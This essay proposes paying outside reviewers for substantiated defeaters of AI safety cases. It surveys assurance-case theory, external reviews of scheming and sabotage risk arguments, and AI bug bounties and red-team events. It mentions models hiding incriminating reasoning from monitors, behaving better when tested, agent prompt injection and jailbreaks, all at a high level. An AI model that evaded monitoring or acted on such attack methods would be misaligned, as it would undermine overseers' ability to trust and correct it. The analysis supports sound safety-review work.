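# Paying reviewers for each substantiated defeater of an AI safety argument

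## What is a defeater, and what would a reviewer be paid for?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate over using it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as still at an early stage. An early paper on the idea, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for arguments that may be about other properties, such as security.

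A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or an inference in a safety argument. Looking for defeaters is already part of writing and reviewing a safety case. Under the proposal, a developer would show its safety case to outside reviewers and pay them for each defeater that someone judges valid, with larger payments for more serious ones. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have run such a scheme for a safety case. The theory of argument behind the proposal is older, and engineers have applied it.

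### A small safety case and three ways to attack it

Suppose a company wants its staff to use an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs on its own, on the company's software. An invented and much shortened safety case for that use might look like this:

- Top claim: the agent is safe enough for staff to use on the company's software.
  - Subclaim A: the agent cannot reach the open internet.
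    - Evidence 1: a report by testers who spent two weeks trying to break out of the agent's sandbox (the sealed-off environment it works in) and failed.
    - Evidence 2: an engineer's check of the network settings.
  - Subclaim B: a monitoring program catches harmful code before anyone runs it.
    - Evidence 3: a trial in which testers planted 200 pieces of harmful code and the monitor flagged every one.

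The structure comes from *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It has "the system is safe" at the top, the elimination of two hazards below that, and three items of evidence at the bottom. Each claim, item of evidence and inference is a node, though diagrams usually leave the inferences implicit. In the coding example, the top claim depends on an unwritten rule, roughly "if the agent cannot reach the internet and the monitor catches harmful code, the agent is safe enough".

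Rules like this one have exceptions. Goodenough and colleagues write the general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence and C the claim. The list ends in dots because nobody ever knows all the exceptions. Each exception is a defeater, and there are three kinds, depending on what they attack.

A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. For example, if a log from last week shows the agent fetching a page from a public website through the server that supplies its software packages, subclaim A is false. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence for a claim. Suppose the testers spent their two weeks on the March version of the sandbox, and engineers rebuilt it in May. Subclaim A may well be true of the new sandbox, but the report no longer gives a reason to believe it. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference rather than the claims or the evidence. If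 the agent can also send messages to staff, it might persuade one of them to email out customer records, so the top claim doesn't follow even if both subclaims are true.

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters both cast doubt on a conclusion, so people tend to confuse them. The 2012 report distinguishes them with an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which Harry is said to be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater would be that Harry renounced his citizenship, which makes the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater would be that both his parents were foreigners not legally settled in Bermuda. His birthplace would then not show that he is a citizen, but he may have become one later by living in the United Kingdom. If he was actually born in London, the premise is false, but he may still be a citizen.

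An undermining or undercutting defeater can be correct even when the system is safe. A developer who pays for defeaters is therefore paying to learn whether its argument justifies its conclusion, and some of the money will go to people who found flaws in the argument for a safe system.

### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues built a method, later called eliminative argumentation, around defeaters. They took its principle, eliminative induction, from Francis Bacon by way of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. It holds that a claim deserves belief only to the extent that someone has removed the reasons for doubting it. In the slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) reduces confidence to "absence of doubt". On this view, a successful test adds confidence only when it removes a doubt that somebody has identified.

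*Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 follow-up paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, uses the keypad of a medical device as its worked example. The claim is that the developer has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. The analyst first asks what would make that claim false and finds three answers: a user may press two keys at once, different users may read the markings differently, or a single press may register twice. Each becomes a rebutting defeater. There is also an undercutting defeater, which is that the list of design errors may be incomplete. Goodenough and his colleagues write that a reviewer can suggest more defeaters at this stage, and that they found it helpful to look for doubts before working out how to answer them.

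The analyst then takes one doubt and refines it. For the markings, the claim to defend becomes "keypad markings are unambiguous". Experts reviewing the design might find an ambiguity, or logs of use might show errors that come from one. The developer has a clean review and clean logs, which looks like the end of the matter, except that both invite further questions:

- The experts may have reviewed a design that is no longer current.
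- Their review process may have been deficient.
- Someone may have recorded the logs inaccurately.
- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The users in the trials may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

That makes six defeaters at the bottom of the tree. Only those count, because they have replaced the broader doubts above them. In the example, the developer has eliminated the first four and has no answer yet to the last two, so confidence in the claim is 4|6, read as "four out of six". The remaining two stay on the record, and the developer can put more work into removing them or openly accept the risk as residual doubt. (Goodenough and colleagues use "residual doubt" more loosely, for any defeater not yet eliminated.) If a defeater turns out to be true, the developer faces a harder choice. The 2012 report gives the example of a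 system that sometimes fails in the cold. Its makers can repair it or narrow the claim to "works reliably above freezing".

The general expression is i out of n, where n is the number of defeaters identified and i is the number eliminated. This is not a fraction, so two out of four should not be reduced to one out of two, which would lose the information that two defeaters are still open. Zero out of n means that nobody has eliminated any defeaters yet, which does not show that the claim is false.

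An example in the 2012 report shows how far this departs from ordinary probability. A program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error so gross that running the block once would expose it. One test runs three of the four blocks successfully. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of such an error, the test raises the probability that the program is clean only from 0.996 to 0.999, so it seems to have achieved almost nothing. But the count of eliminated doubts goes from 0/4 to 3/4. The report then adds three undermining doubts about the test: whether the check for success was reliable, whether the results belong to the current version, and whether the record of which blocks ran is right. None of these is eliminated. The report also adds one undercutting doubt about the inference, which a short proof eliminates, so the count becomes 4/8.

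The count's inventors list some of its weaknesses. If one argued about the same program using its two possible paths instead of its four blocks, the same test would score 1/2 instead of 3/4, even though just as much would remain unknown. They also concede that defeaters differ in likelihood and importance while the count treats them all alike, which is reason enough not to set prices by it.

I think of greater concern for outside review is who writes the list.

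Total confidence, n out of n, means that the developer has answered every doubt that somebody wrote down, which is easier when the list is short. If a reviewer noticed a seventh doubt about the keypad markings, 4|6 would change to 4|7. The keypad would be no worse, since the seventh doubt applied all along.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared conventional assurance cases for it from 2010 and switched to the eliminative technique for its 2018 certification. The company found that the technique let its engineers doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and that the resulting case appeared more honest. Because the company was judging its own work, this shows little more than that the technique is usable in a real certification.

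### Defeaters that can themselves be defeated

An eliminative argument starts from the negative claim "the system is unsafe" and tries to refute it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer to start with a positive argument. In Assurance 2.0, a method and software tool for building assurance cases, the developer first argues that the system has the desired property, and defeaters then serve as criticisms of that argument. Eliminative argumentation is still possible as a special case, in which the developer attaches the exact negation of a claim as a defeater and refutes it.

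The bigger change for a payment scheme is that a defeater gets its own argument. It starts as a doubt, recorded in a note attached to a node, which may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody investigates, and either drops the doubt or turns it into a specific counterclaim with its own supporting argument and evidence. If that support is sound, the defeater is confirmed, and the developer must change the argument, and possibly the system, unless the flaw is minor enough to accept as a residual risk. If the defeater is a false alarm, somebody refutes it with a further argument, which may be a second defeater aimed at the first. A refuted defeater has no further effect on the case, but it can stay in the file for the next person with the same worry.

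In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. A confirmed defeater makes the claim it challenges unsupported, and the claims above it, up to the top claim, become unsupported too. Falsity generally does not spread this way. If subclaim A about the internet is false, the claim that the coding agent is safe enough becomes unsupported, not false, because the agent might be safe enough for some other reason. Inferring that the agent is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

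An uninvestigated doubt has the same effect on the top claim as a confirmed defeater. That is sensible for a developer who wants to know whether a case is finished, but the rules treat a vague suspicion the same as a proof, and a small flaw the same as a large one. Anyone who wants to pay for defeaters needs a separate way to judge how strong the evidence for each one is and how large a flaw it reveals.

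The report's example is a light fitting. An electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A defeater challenges the assumption that this is enough, since the parts may work today but fail soon. Its supporting argument has three branches, one for each part, and any one branch would be enough to confirm it. The bulb is a long-life LED, so a second-level defeater refutes the bulb branch. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the original defeater is neither confirmed nor refuted. The top claim is therefore unsupported, and the electrician learns that the case should address future failure.

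The person who raised that defeater identified a real gap, and the case improved because of her, but she had not shown that any part would fail. Whether she would be paid depends on how much support the rules require. Bloomfield and colleagues remark that in normal practice one would assume that the light could fail in the near future, treat the defeater as confirmed and revise the case at once. Under stricter rules, the same observation would remain unconfirmed, so a scheme that pays only for substantiated defeaters has to set its standard of proof beforehand.

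Two features of Assurance 2.0 make the search for defeaters more pressing. The software treats every step of an argument as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it, so a case that nobody has challenged can look much like one that has survived challenges, apart from any old defeaters its authors kept as commentary. The 2024 report also deliberately leaves out how to search for defeaters systematically, a task it compares to hazard analysis and defers to a separate document.

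### The proposal in its simplest form

A developer could pay reviewers to search for defeaters. A reviewer submits a defeater by naming the node it attacks, stating the counterclaim, and giving the argument and evidence for it. An adjudicator judges whether the defeater holds, under a standard the developer announced in advance. If it does, the adjudicator rates its severity, meaning how much it weakens the top claim, and the developer pays the amount set for that rating.

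In the coding example, a reviewer might notice that neither subclaim covers the agent's messages to staff. She submits an undercutting defeater against the step from the two subclaims to the top claim, supported by a trial in a mock company where the agent persuaded two of ten people to email records out. The sandbox and the monitor both worked as the case claims, so she is paid for showing that the two subclaims don't establish the top claim.

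Bringing in outsiders is meant to counter confirmation bias. Bloomfield and colleagues regard it as a valid concern about any positive safety argument that human judgement is fallible and tends to confirm what people already believe. They think vigorous sceptical debate is the best defence, and want developers to raise doubts about their own work deliberately. But those developers wrote the argument and usually want the product to ship. BlackBerry QNX acknowledges this conflict in an aside, noting that exposing hidden weaknesses may not help a company that is trying to get an inadequate product through certification. A reviewer who earns money only by finding what the developers missed has an interest in exposing those weaknesses.

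That opposite interest is also a problem, because someone who profits from doubt is biased too. Goodenough and colleagues admit that people could in principle go on raising doubts forever, though in practice they stop when no further doubt seems credible. A scheme that paid for every doubt would go on paying until the money ran out, so reviewers would be paid only for defeaters that an adjudicator has found to hold. A sceptic could add that formal safety processes already include several layers of review, so paid reviewers would need to find things those layers miss. The literature on defeaters cannot settle whether they would, because neither Bloomfield's group nor Goodenough's discusses paying anyone. The case for payment rests on a plausible story about incentives.

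### Safety cases at AI developers in late 2026

None of this matters much unless AI developers write safety cases. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies as of 2025, quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that the developer has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to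 make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

One of OpenAI's training safety guidelines comes close to a search for defeaters. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the training team first writes a safety case. Another team member then looks for holes in it and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. However, the dissenter is an insider who has to find fault with colleagues' work, and the article doesn't mention any payment for finding holes.

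Safety cases seem to have become more routine at OpenAI since then, at least by the company's own account. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among its new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. A safety review is looser than a safety case, and the post does not equate the two. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that at the start of December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. They left open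 how anyone would enforce this.

OpenAI has also begun to give outside assessors access to its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the agreements, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers responsible. OpenAI hopes that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which is also what a developer would want from paid defeaters. But each firm has an agreed subject, such as METR's assessments of alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A scheme open to any reviewer with a good objection would require the developer to show its safety case to people it had not picked.

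## What have reviewers of AI systems and safety arguments been paid for so far?

Outsiders have reviewed AI developers' safety arguments from end to end and earned money for finding flaws in AI models, but these two practices have mostly been separate. The closest anyone seems to have come to combining them was a two-day event at a hacking conference in 2024, where people could earn $500 by showing that a model's documentation had to change.

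### Reviews of a whole argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is about scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini's aims are good, which would be much harder. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its aims were bad, and the argument has two branches:

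- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a grasp of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, going by its poor results on test tasks that stand in for them.

The conclusion follows if both branches hold, so a critic has to show that severe harm is possible without one of the two abilities, or that the tests are weak evidence of what the model could do in real use.

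*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., April 2026) describes a review by a team of six. The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop. Each member worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

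The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid anchoring on each other's. They then checked its scope and stated purpose, drew up their own model of the system, and brainstormed ways an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm. Two members went through every element of the argument, one branch each, and criticised each other's work. The team labelled a diagram of the case with the resulting list of defeaters. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

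Two reviewers tried to weigh the test results by asking, for each claim, how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found this a useful discipline but didn't trust the numbers enough to report them, because the likelihoods were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

Many of the concerns in the final review were already on the lists from the first reading, at least when the team pooled them. So it seems that noticing concerns took fairly little time, and that most of the four person-months went into working out whether they were right and how much they mattered. A scheme that pays only for substantiated defeaters would have to make that assessment worth a reviewer's time.

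The reviewers also did a lot of work to fill gaps in the case. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with its 185,000 or so employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Barrett and colleagues remark that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A reviewer paid per defeater would have to do this groundwork before knowing whether she would earn anything from it.

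The team doesn't mention payment in describing its methods. Neither does METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, in the closest comparable work.

METR has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These reports use claims and evidence to reach a conclusion about risk, much as safety cases do, though Anthropic does not call them that. The first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the models themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this claim but had reservations.

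METR had far better access than the DeepMind reviewers. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, an internal review of the report and written answers to questions, and let it interview an employee. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions behind the argument. One was that training had not taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. If it had, monitoring that reasoning would be pointless. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to hide such thoughts was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

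This was an important undermining defeater. Under a payment scheme, it would be awkward to say who had discovered it, because METR only asked the question and Anthropic's staff found the answer.

METR labels each of its disagreements by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue introduces real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect it. These labels rate argument severity, because they depend on the effect on the conclusion rather than on how much damage the model could do. An earlier version of the 2025 review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one had 9 and 3. Some of the remaining issues were new, and Anthropic had also dealt with others that METR raised in conversation, so the drop of 11 doesn't show how many issues were fixed.

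A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several subclaims weak and was particularly worried that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

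### A true conclusion with inadequate support

METR's May 2026 review covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the claim was true but that the section did not adequately support it.

The problem was mostly with the evidence. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they could no longer rule much out, and the company relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the objections include the following:

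- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- Five people at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which might have nudged them towards answers implying less risk.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for all other fields, without arguing that it would be automated before, say, work on biological weapons.
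- AI could speed up AI research enormously while humans still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.

The first two are doubts about the evidence, and the last two are about the inference. None of them shows that Opus 4.6 is dangerous. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating a risky field.

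METR labeled none of the issues "critical", but only because it took this outside evidence into account. Without it, METR would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. The same flaw in the argument can therefore get different ratings, depending on what the rater already knows about the model. Any scheme that pays by severity would need a rule for how raters treat such outside evidence.

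METR shared two versions of the review with Anthropic, one of the section as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. The section had said that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and the first correction would make clear that one of the 16 participants had never directly answered the question. The second would call the improvements in tooling "modest", as the survey had. Given these expected corrections, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor ones. Both corrections concern wording, and neither fixes the weak survey at the centre of the argument.

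Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR says this was because the process was still a pilot, and it wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. Anthropic made no redactions to the May review. Still, under such terms the public learns about an objection only if the company allows it, and nothing guarantees that a review takes place at all. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

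### Bounties for flaws in models

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security holes. OpenAI at first thought bounties suited its websites and apps but not its models. According to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, the company said that problems with models were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that addressing them often takes substantial research.

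OpenAI has since partly changed its position. On 25 March 2026 it launched a public bounty for safety problems that would not count as security holes (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty mainly covers attacks on agents, such as hiding instructions in a web page that make a user's agent leak private data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI also rewards reports of some leaks of its proprietary information and ways around its account controls. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are out of scope. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the report includes a specific remedy.

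The launch post gives no reward amounts. A few days later, DIGIT reported two rewards averaging $500, while OpenAI's ordinary security programme had rewarded 417 bugs.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the total had risen to six rewards by June 2026 and that the average over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. (It dates the programme to July 2025, well before the public launch.) Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepted or rejected. The essay also criticises the 50% rule, since a terrorist needs a jailbreak to work only once.

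That objection is right about harm, but a reproducibility rule also helps the people who judge the reports. They can confirm an attack in a few minutes if it works half the time, but an attack that worked once in a thousand attempts is hard to tell from a fluke.

OpenAI runs separate private contests for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions about biological and chemical dangers and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer them all. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. A later contest for GPT-5.5 offered the same top prize for five questions.

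Anthropic pays more for a narrower target. The terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offer up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from giving dangerous information. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. Participants get free access to the model and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, as scored by an internal rubric. The maximum payment was $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in the 2025 contest, which the company announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

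Anthropic also paid four teams a total of $55,000 in a February 2025 jailbreak challenge. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of Claude, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One winning team had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline one, and the other two passed all eight levels with a collection of separate jailbreaks. So Anthropic was willing to pay for results that fell short of the advertised target.

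Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic alone decides which submissions qualify, and a rejected participant can't publish the finding so that others can judge whether the rejection was fair. This would be a bad feature to copy for safety cases, because one purpose of outside review is to give the public some reason to trust the conclusion.

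The organisers of the 2024 event at DEF CON, a hacking conference, had considered this difference. AI Village's *Prior Events & GRT2* contrasts competitions with bounty programmes. Once a competition has awarded its prizes, the organisers owe the losers no explanation. In a bounty programme, rejecting a finding has consequences for the company. The platform Bugcrowd has a "make-it-right" fund that pays researchers when a company should have paid but didn't, and a company that causes too many of these payments may lose its place on the platform. If a company runs its own programme, a researcher whose finding is rejected can publish it immediately, because the company has just said that it isn't a vulnerability.

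### Generative Red Team 2

AI Village held Generative Red Team 2 in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers.

The organisers wanted participants to attack what the institute said about OLMo as well as OLMo itself. Nobody can show that a model violates its intended design if the developer has never stated one, so the institute wrote a new model card, a public document that describes a model's purpose and performance. In the card, the institute stated OLMo's purpose and gave benchmark scores as evidence that OLMo could serve it. The institute also claimed that OLMo supported all the common uses of a language model and that WildGuard would block harmful ones.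 It deliberately made these claims too ambitious so that participants would have something to refute.

Participants submitted flaw reports, each containing prompts, the model's outputs and an argument that the outputs contradicted the card. Judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, read the reports on site over two days. They used a rubric to assess whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it violated the documentation. The software logged every prompt, so nobody could run a hundred prompts and show the judges only the five that made the model fail.

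In all, 495 people produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The rules changed on the first day. Most of the hackers came from computer security, where one working exploit proves that a hole exists, and they submitted single prompts that had made OLMo misbehave. The judges sent most of these back. The organisers explained that evening, in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, that a system that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail about once in every hundred attempts, so anyone patient enough can find a failure. To show that the card is wrong, a participant has to find a category of prompts where the model fails far more often than the card implies. For example, if the card implied a 1% failure rate and 20 out of 50 prompts of one type produced bad answers, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

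The organisers raised the main bounty from $50 to $500 for anyone who showed that the model card needed changing. They also added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt that violated the card, to keep newcomers interested. The judges then reassessed every report they had received and paid more than 20 bounties under the new rules. Most were for jailbreaks, which people could produce quickly for $50 each, so the organisers immediately excluded jailbreaks from the lower tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only if it showed a general failure.

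McGregor and colleagues describe one participant, a security engineer, who was annoyed when the judges rejected his single prompts, happier when the $50 tier was introduced, and annoyed again when they stopped paying it for jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers pay mainly for systematic violations and keep a small, capped reward for individual examples.

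The other participant they describe is a better example for someone looking for defeaters. This policy researcher noticed that "all common uses" would include legal advice and asked OLMo legal questions. It readily answered, sometimes with wrong or invented law. The Allen Institute changed the card to say that OLMo was not suitable for legal advice, but left the model the same. In effect, the researcher had found a rebutting defeater, and the developer dealt with it by narrowing the claim.

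Other Allen Institute documents already ruled out legal advice, but participants had not seen them. The event drew attention to this limit, which the institute already knew about, because the card did not mention it.

While processing reports, the judges also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. A guaranteed refusal would have blocked many of the jailbreaks. Nobody had been looking for this flaw, and the participants couldn't have known about it, but their reports led the judges to it. The card's claims about WildGuard therefore did not describe the system that participants tested.

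This is the closest precedent for paying for defeaters, since the $500 payment depended on proving a document wrong. But a model card is a much simpler target than a safety case. OLMo's card had claims and benchmark scores with little reasoning to connect them, so the obvious way to challenge it was to run the model and look for outputs that contradicted a claim. That method finds rebutting defeaters, but it would have been of little use against DeepMind's first branch, where the dispute is about whether severe harm requires stealth, or against Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be the first field to be automated.

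McGregor and colleagues also point out that with a model card like OLMo's, people assume every use is acceptable and rule uses out as they find problems, while a safety case is an argument for particular uses. The policy researcher's method depended on the model card approach. If OLMo had come with a safety case for summarising news articles, its bad legal advice would have been irrelevant.

### Flaws in a system and flaws in an argument

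OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties pay for flaws in a system, meaning that the model or its safeguards do something harmful or forbidden. METR and the DeepMind reviewers mostly found flaws in an argument, meaning that its reasons do not justify its conclusion. A single discovery can expose both kinds of flaw, as when a log in the invented safety case showed the coding agent fetching a public web page.

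But each kind of flaw can occur without the other. Suppose the safety case were that the monitor catches at least 95% of harmful code and that staff can safely clean up the rest. Someone who gets one harmful program past the monitor has found a flaw in the system, and OpenAI or Anthropic might pay for something similar. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a 95% catch rate leaves room for a few misses. The judges at DEF CON sent back so many single prompts for the same reason.

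Conversely, METR's objections to the survey would be valid even if Opus 4.6 were perfectly safe. A bounty for model flaws would pay nothing for them, because there is no bad output to submit. But they matter to anyone who has to rely on Anthropic's reasoning, and they will matter more if the company uses the same kind of survey for a more capable model, when METR may not have months of public use as other evidence.

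The remedies also differ. A developer fixes a flawed system by changing it, but can fix a flawed argument by collecting better evidence, narrowing the claim or, as with the word "modest", correcting a sentence. Some of these repairs are so small that a developer may resent paying for them. But the Allen Institute's new line about legal advice was also a small change, and it could keep a lawyer from citing invented cases in a court filing.

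For a payment scheme, the biggest practical difference is how to check a finding. To verify a prompt injection, OpenAI can run it 20 times and count how often it works. No such test exists for METR's point about AI research and biology, so someone who knows both fields well enough to assess the objection has to read it and decide whether Anthropic omitted an argument it needed.

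## When does a claimed defeater count as substantiated?

Safety engineers normally put the burden of proof on the developer. In eliminative argumentation, a reviewer only has to write down a plausible doubt, and confidence stays lower until the developer deals with it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same principle to AI, treating a safety case as incomplete until the developer has resolved every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

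A developer should investigate whether a dangerous system could hurt people without waiting for proof that it will. But reviewers shouldn't be paid for doubts alone, because doubts are easy to raise, and evaluators may raise them, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, just to get a clearer explanation of some part of the case. To be paid, a reviewer should have to prove something short of the system being unsafe.

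A footnote in the same report suggests what that might be. If the top claim is "the system is safe", a verdict of "unsupported" only means that somebody has more work to do. If the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", "unsupported" is as bad as "false". A reviewer of a safety case is testing the second claim, so she shouldn't have to show that the coding agent will leak customer records, only that the case needed to rule this out and didn't.

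She still has to prove that her counterclaim is true and that it matters. The testers in the coding example might all be left-handed, for instance, but that wouldn't weaken their report. The Assurance 2.0 software treats defeaters as relevant and leaves people to judge whether each one affects the node it points to.

The scheme also has to specify how sure the adjudicator must be. *Certus* (2025), which describes a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, treats the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree. Even a weak doubt can be impossible to rule out. Payment therefore needs a cut-off on this scale, and the natural choice is the one civil courts use, "more likely than not". A criminal court's standard would be too strict, because a developer who rejects a good objection may go on relying on a broken argument, whereas one who pays for a bad objection loses some money.

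### Five standards of proof

The most lenient rule would pay for a credible mechanism, meaning a specific account, which an informed person can't dismiss, of how a claim, an item of evidence or an inference could fail. The developer would then pay for many plausible accounts that are wrong. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give an example from their work on small drones in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. The safety case claims that the battery has enough charge for the flight, and the defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." That can happen, but nobody has shown that it did. A person could write fifty of these in an afternoon, or get a language model to do it. The rule would also reject some of the best findings. If a log shows the coding agent fetching a public web page and nobody can work out how, the reviewer has found a failure but can't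 give the mechanism the rule requires.

Requiring a demonstration would solve both problems. The reviewer would have to make the failure happen, or produce a record of it, so that somebody else can check. OpenAI's bounty already works this way, requiring that an attack succeed at least half the time. But a demonstration rule would exclude many good objections to arguments, such as METR's point about AI research and biology. A reviewer who suspects that an agent could shut down a power grid can't reasonably test this by trying it, and a reviewer without access to the agent may know which test would expose a flaw but have no way to run it. The developer would also pay for some demonstrations that prove too little. For example, people in a mock company may email out customer records because they know the customers aren't real.

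In another approach, the reviewer makes an initial case, the developer gets perhaps thirty days to reply, and the adjudicator decides whether the doubt still stands. This suits disputes that no experiment can settle, and it gives the work to whoever has the information. The drone's makers, for example, can look up in minutes when they last calibrated the battery monitor. The drawback is that a slow or careless developer would pay for bad objections that it failed to answer.

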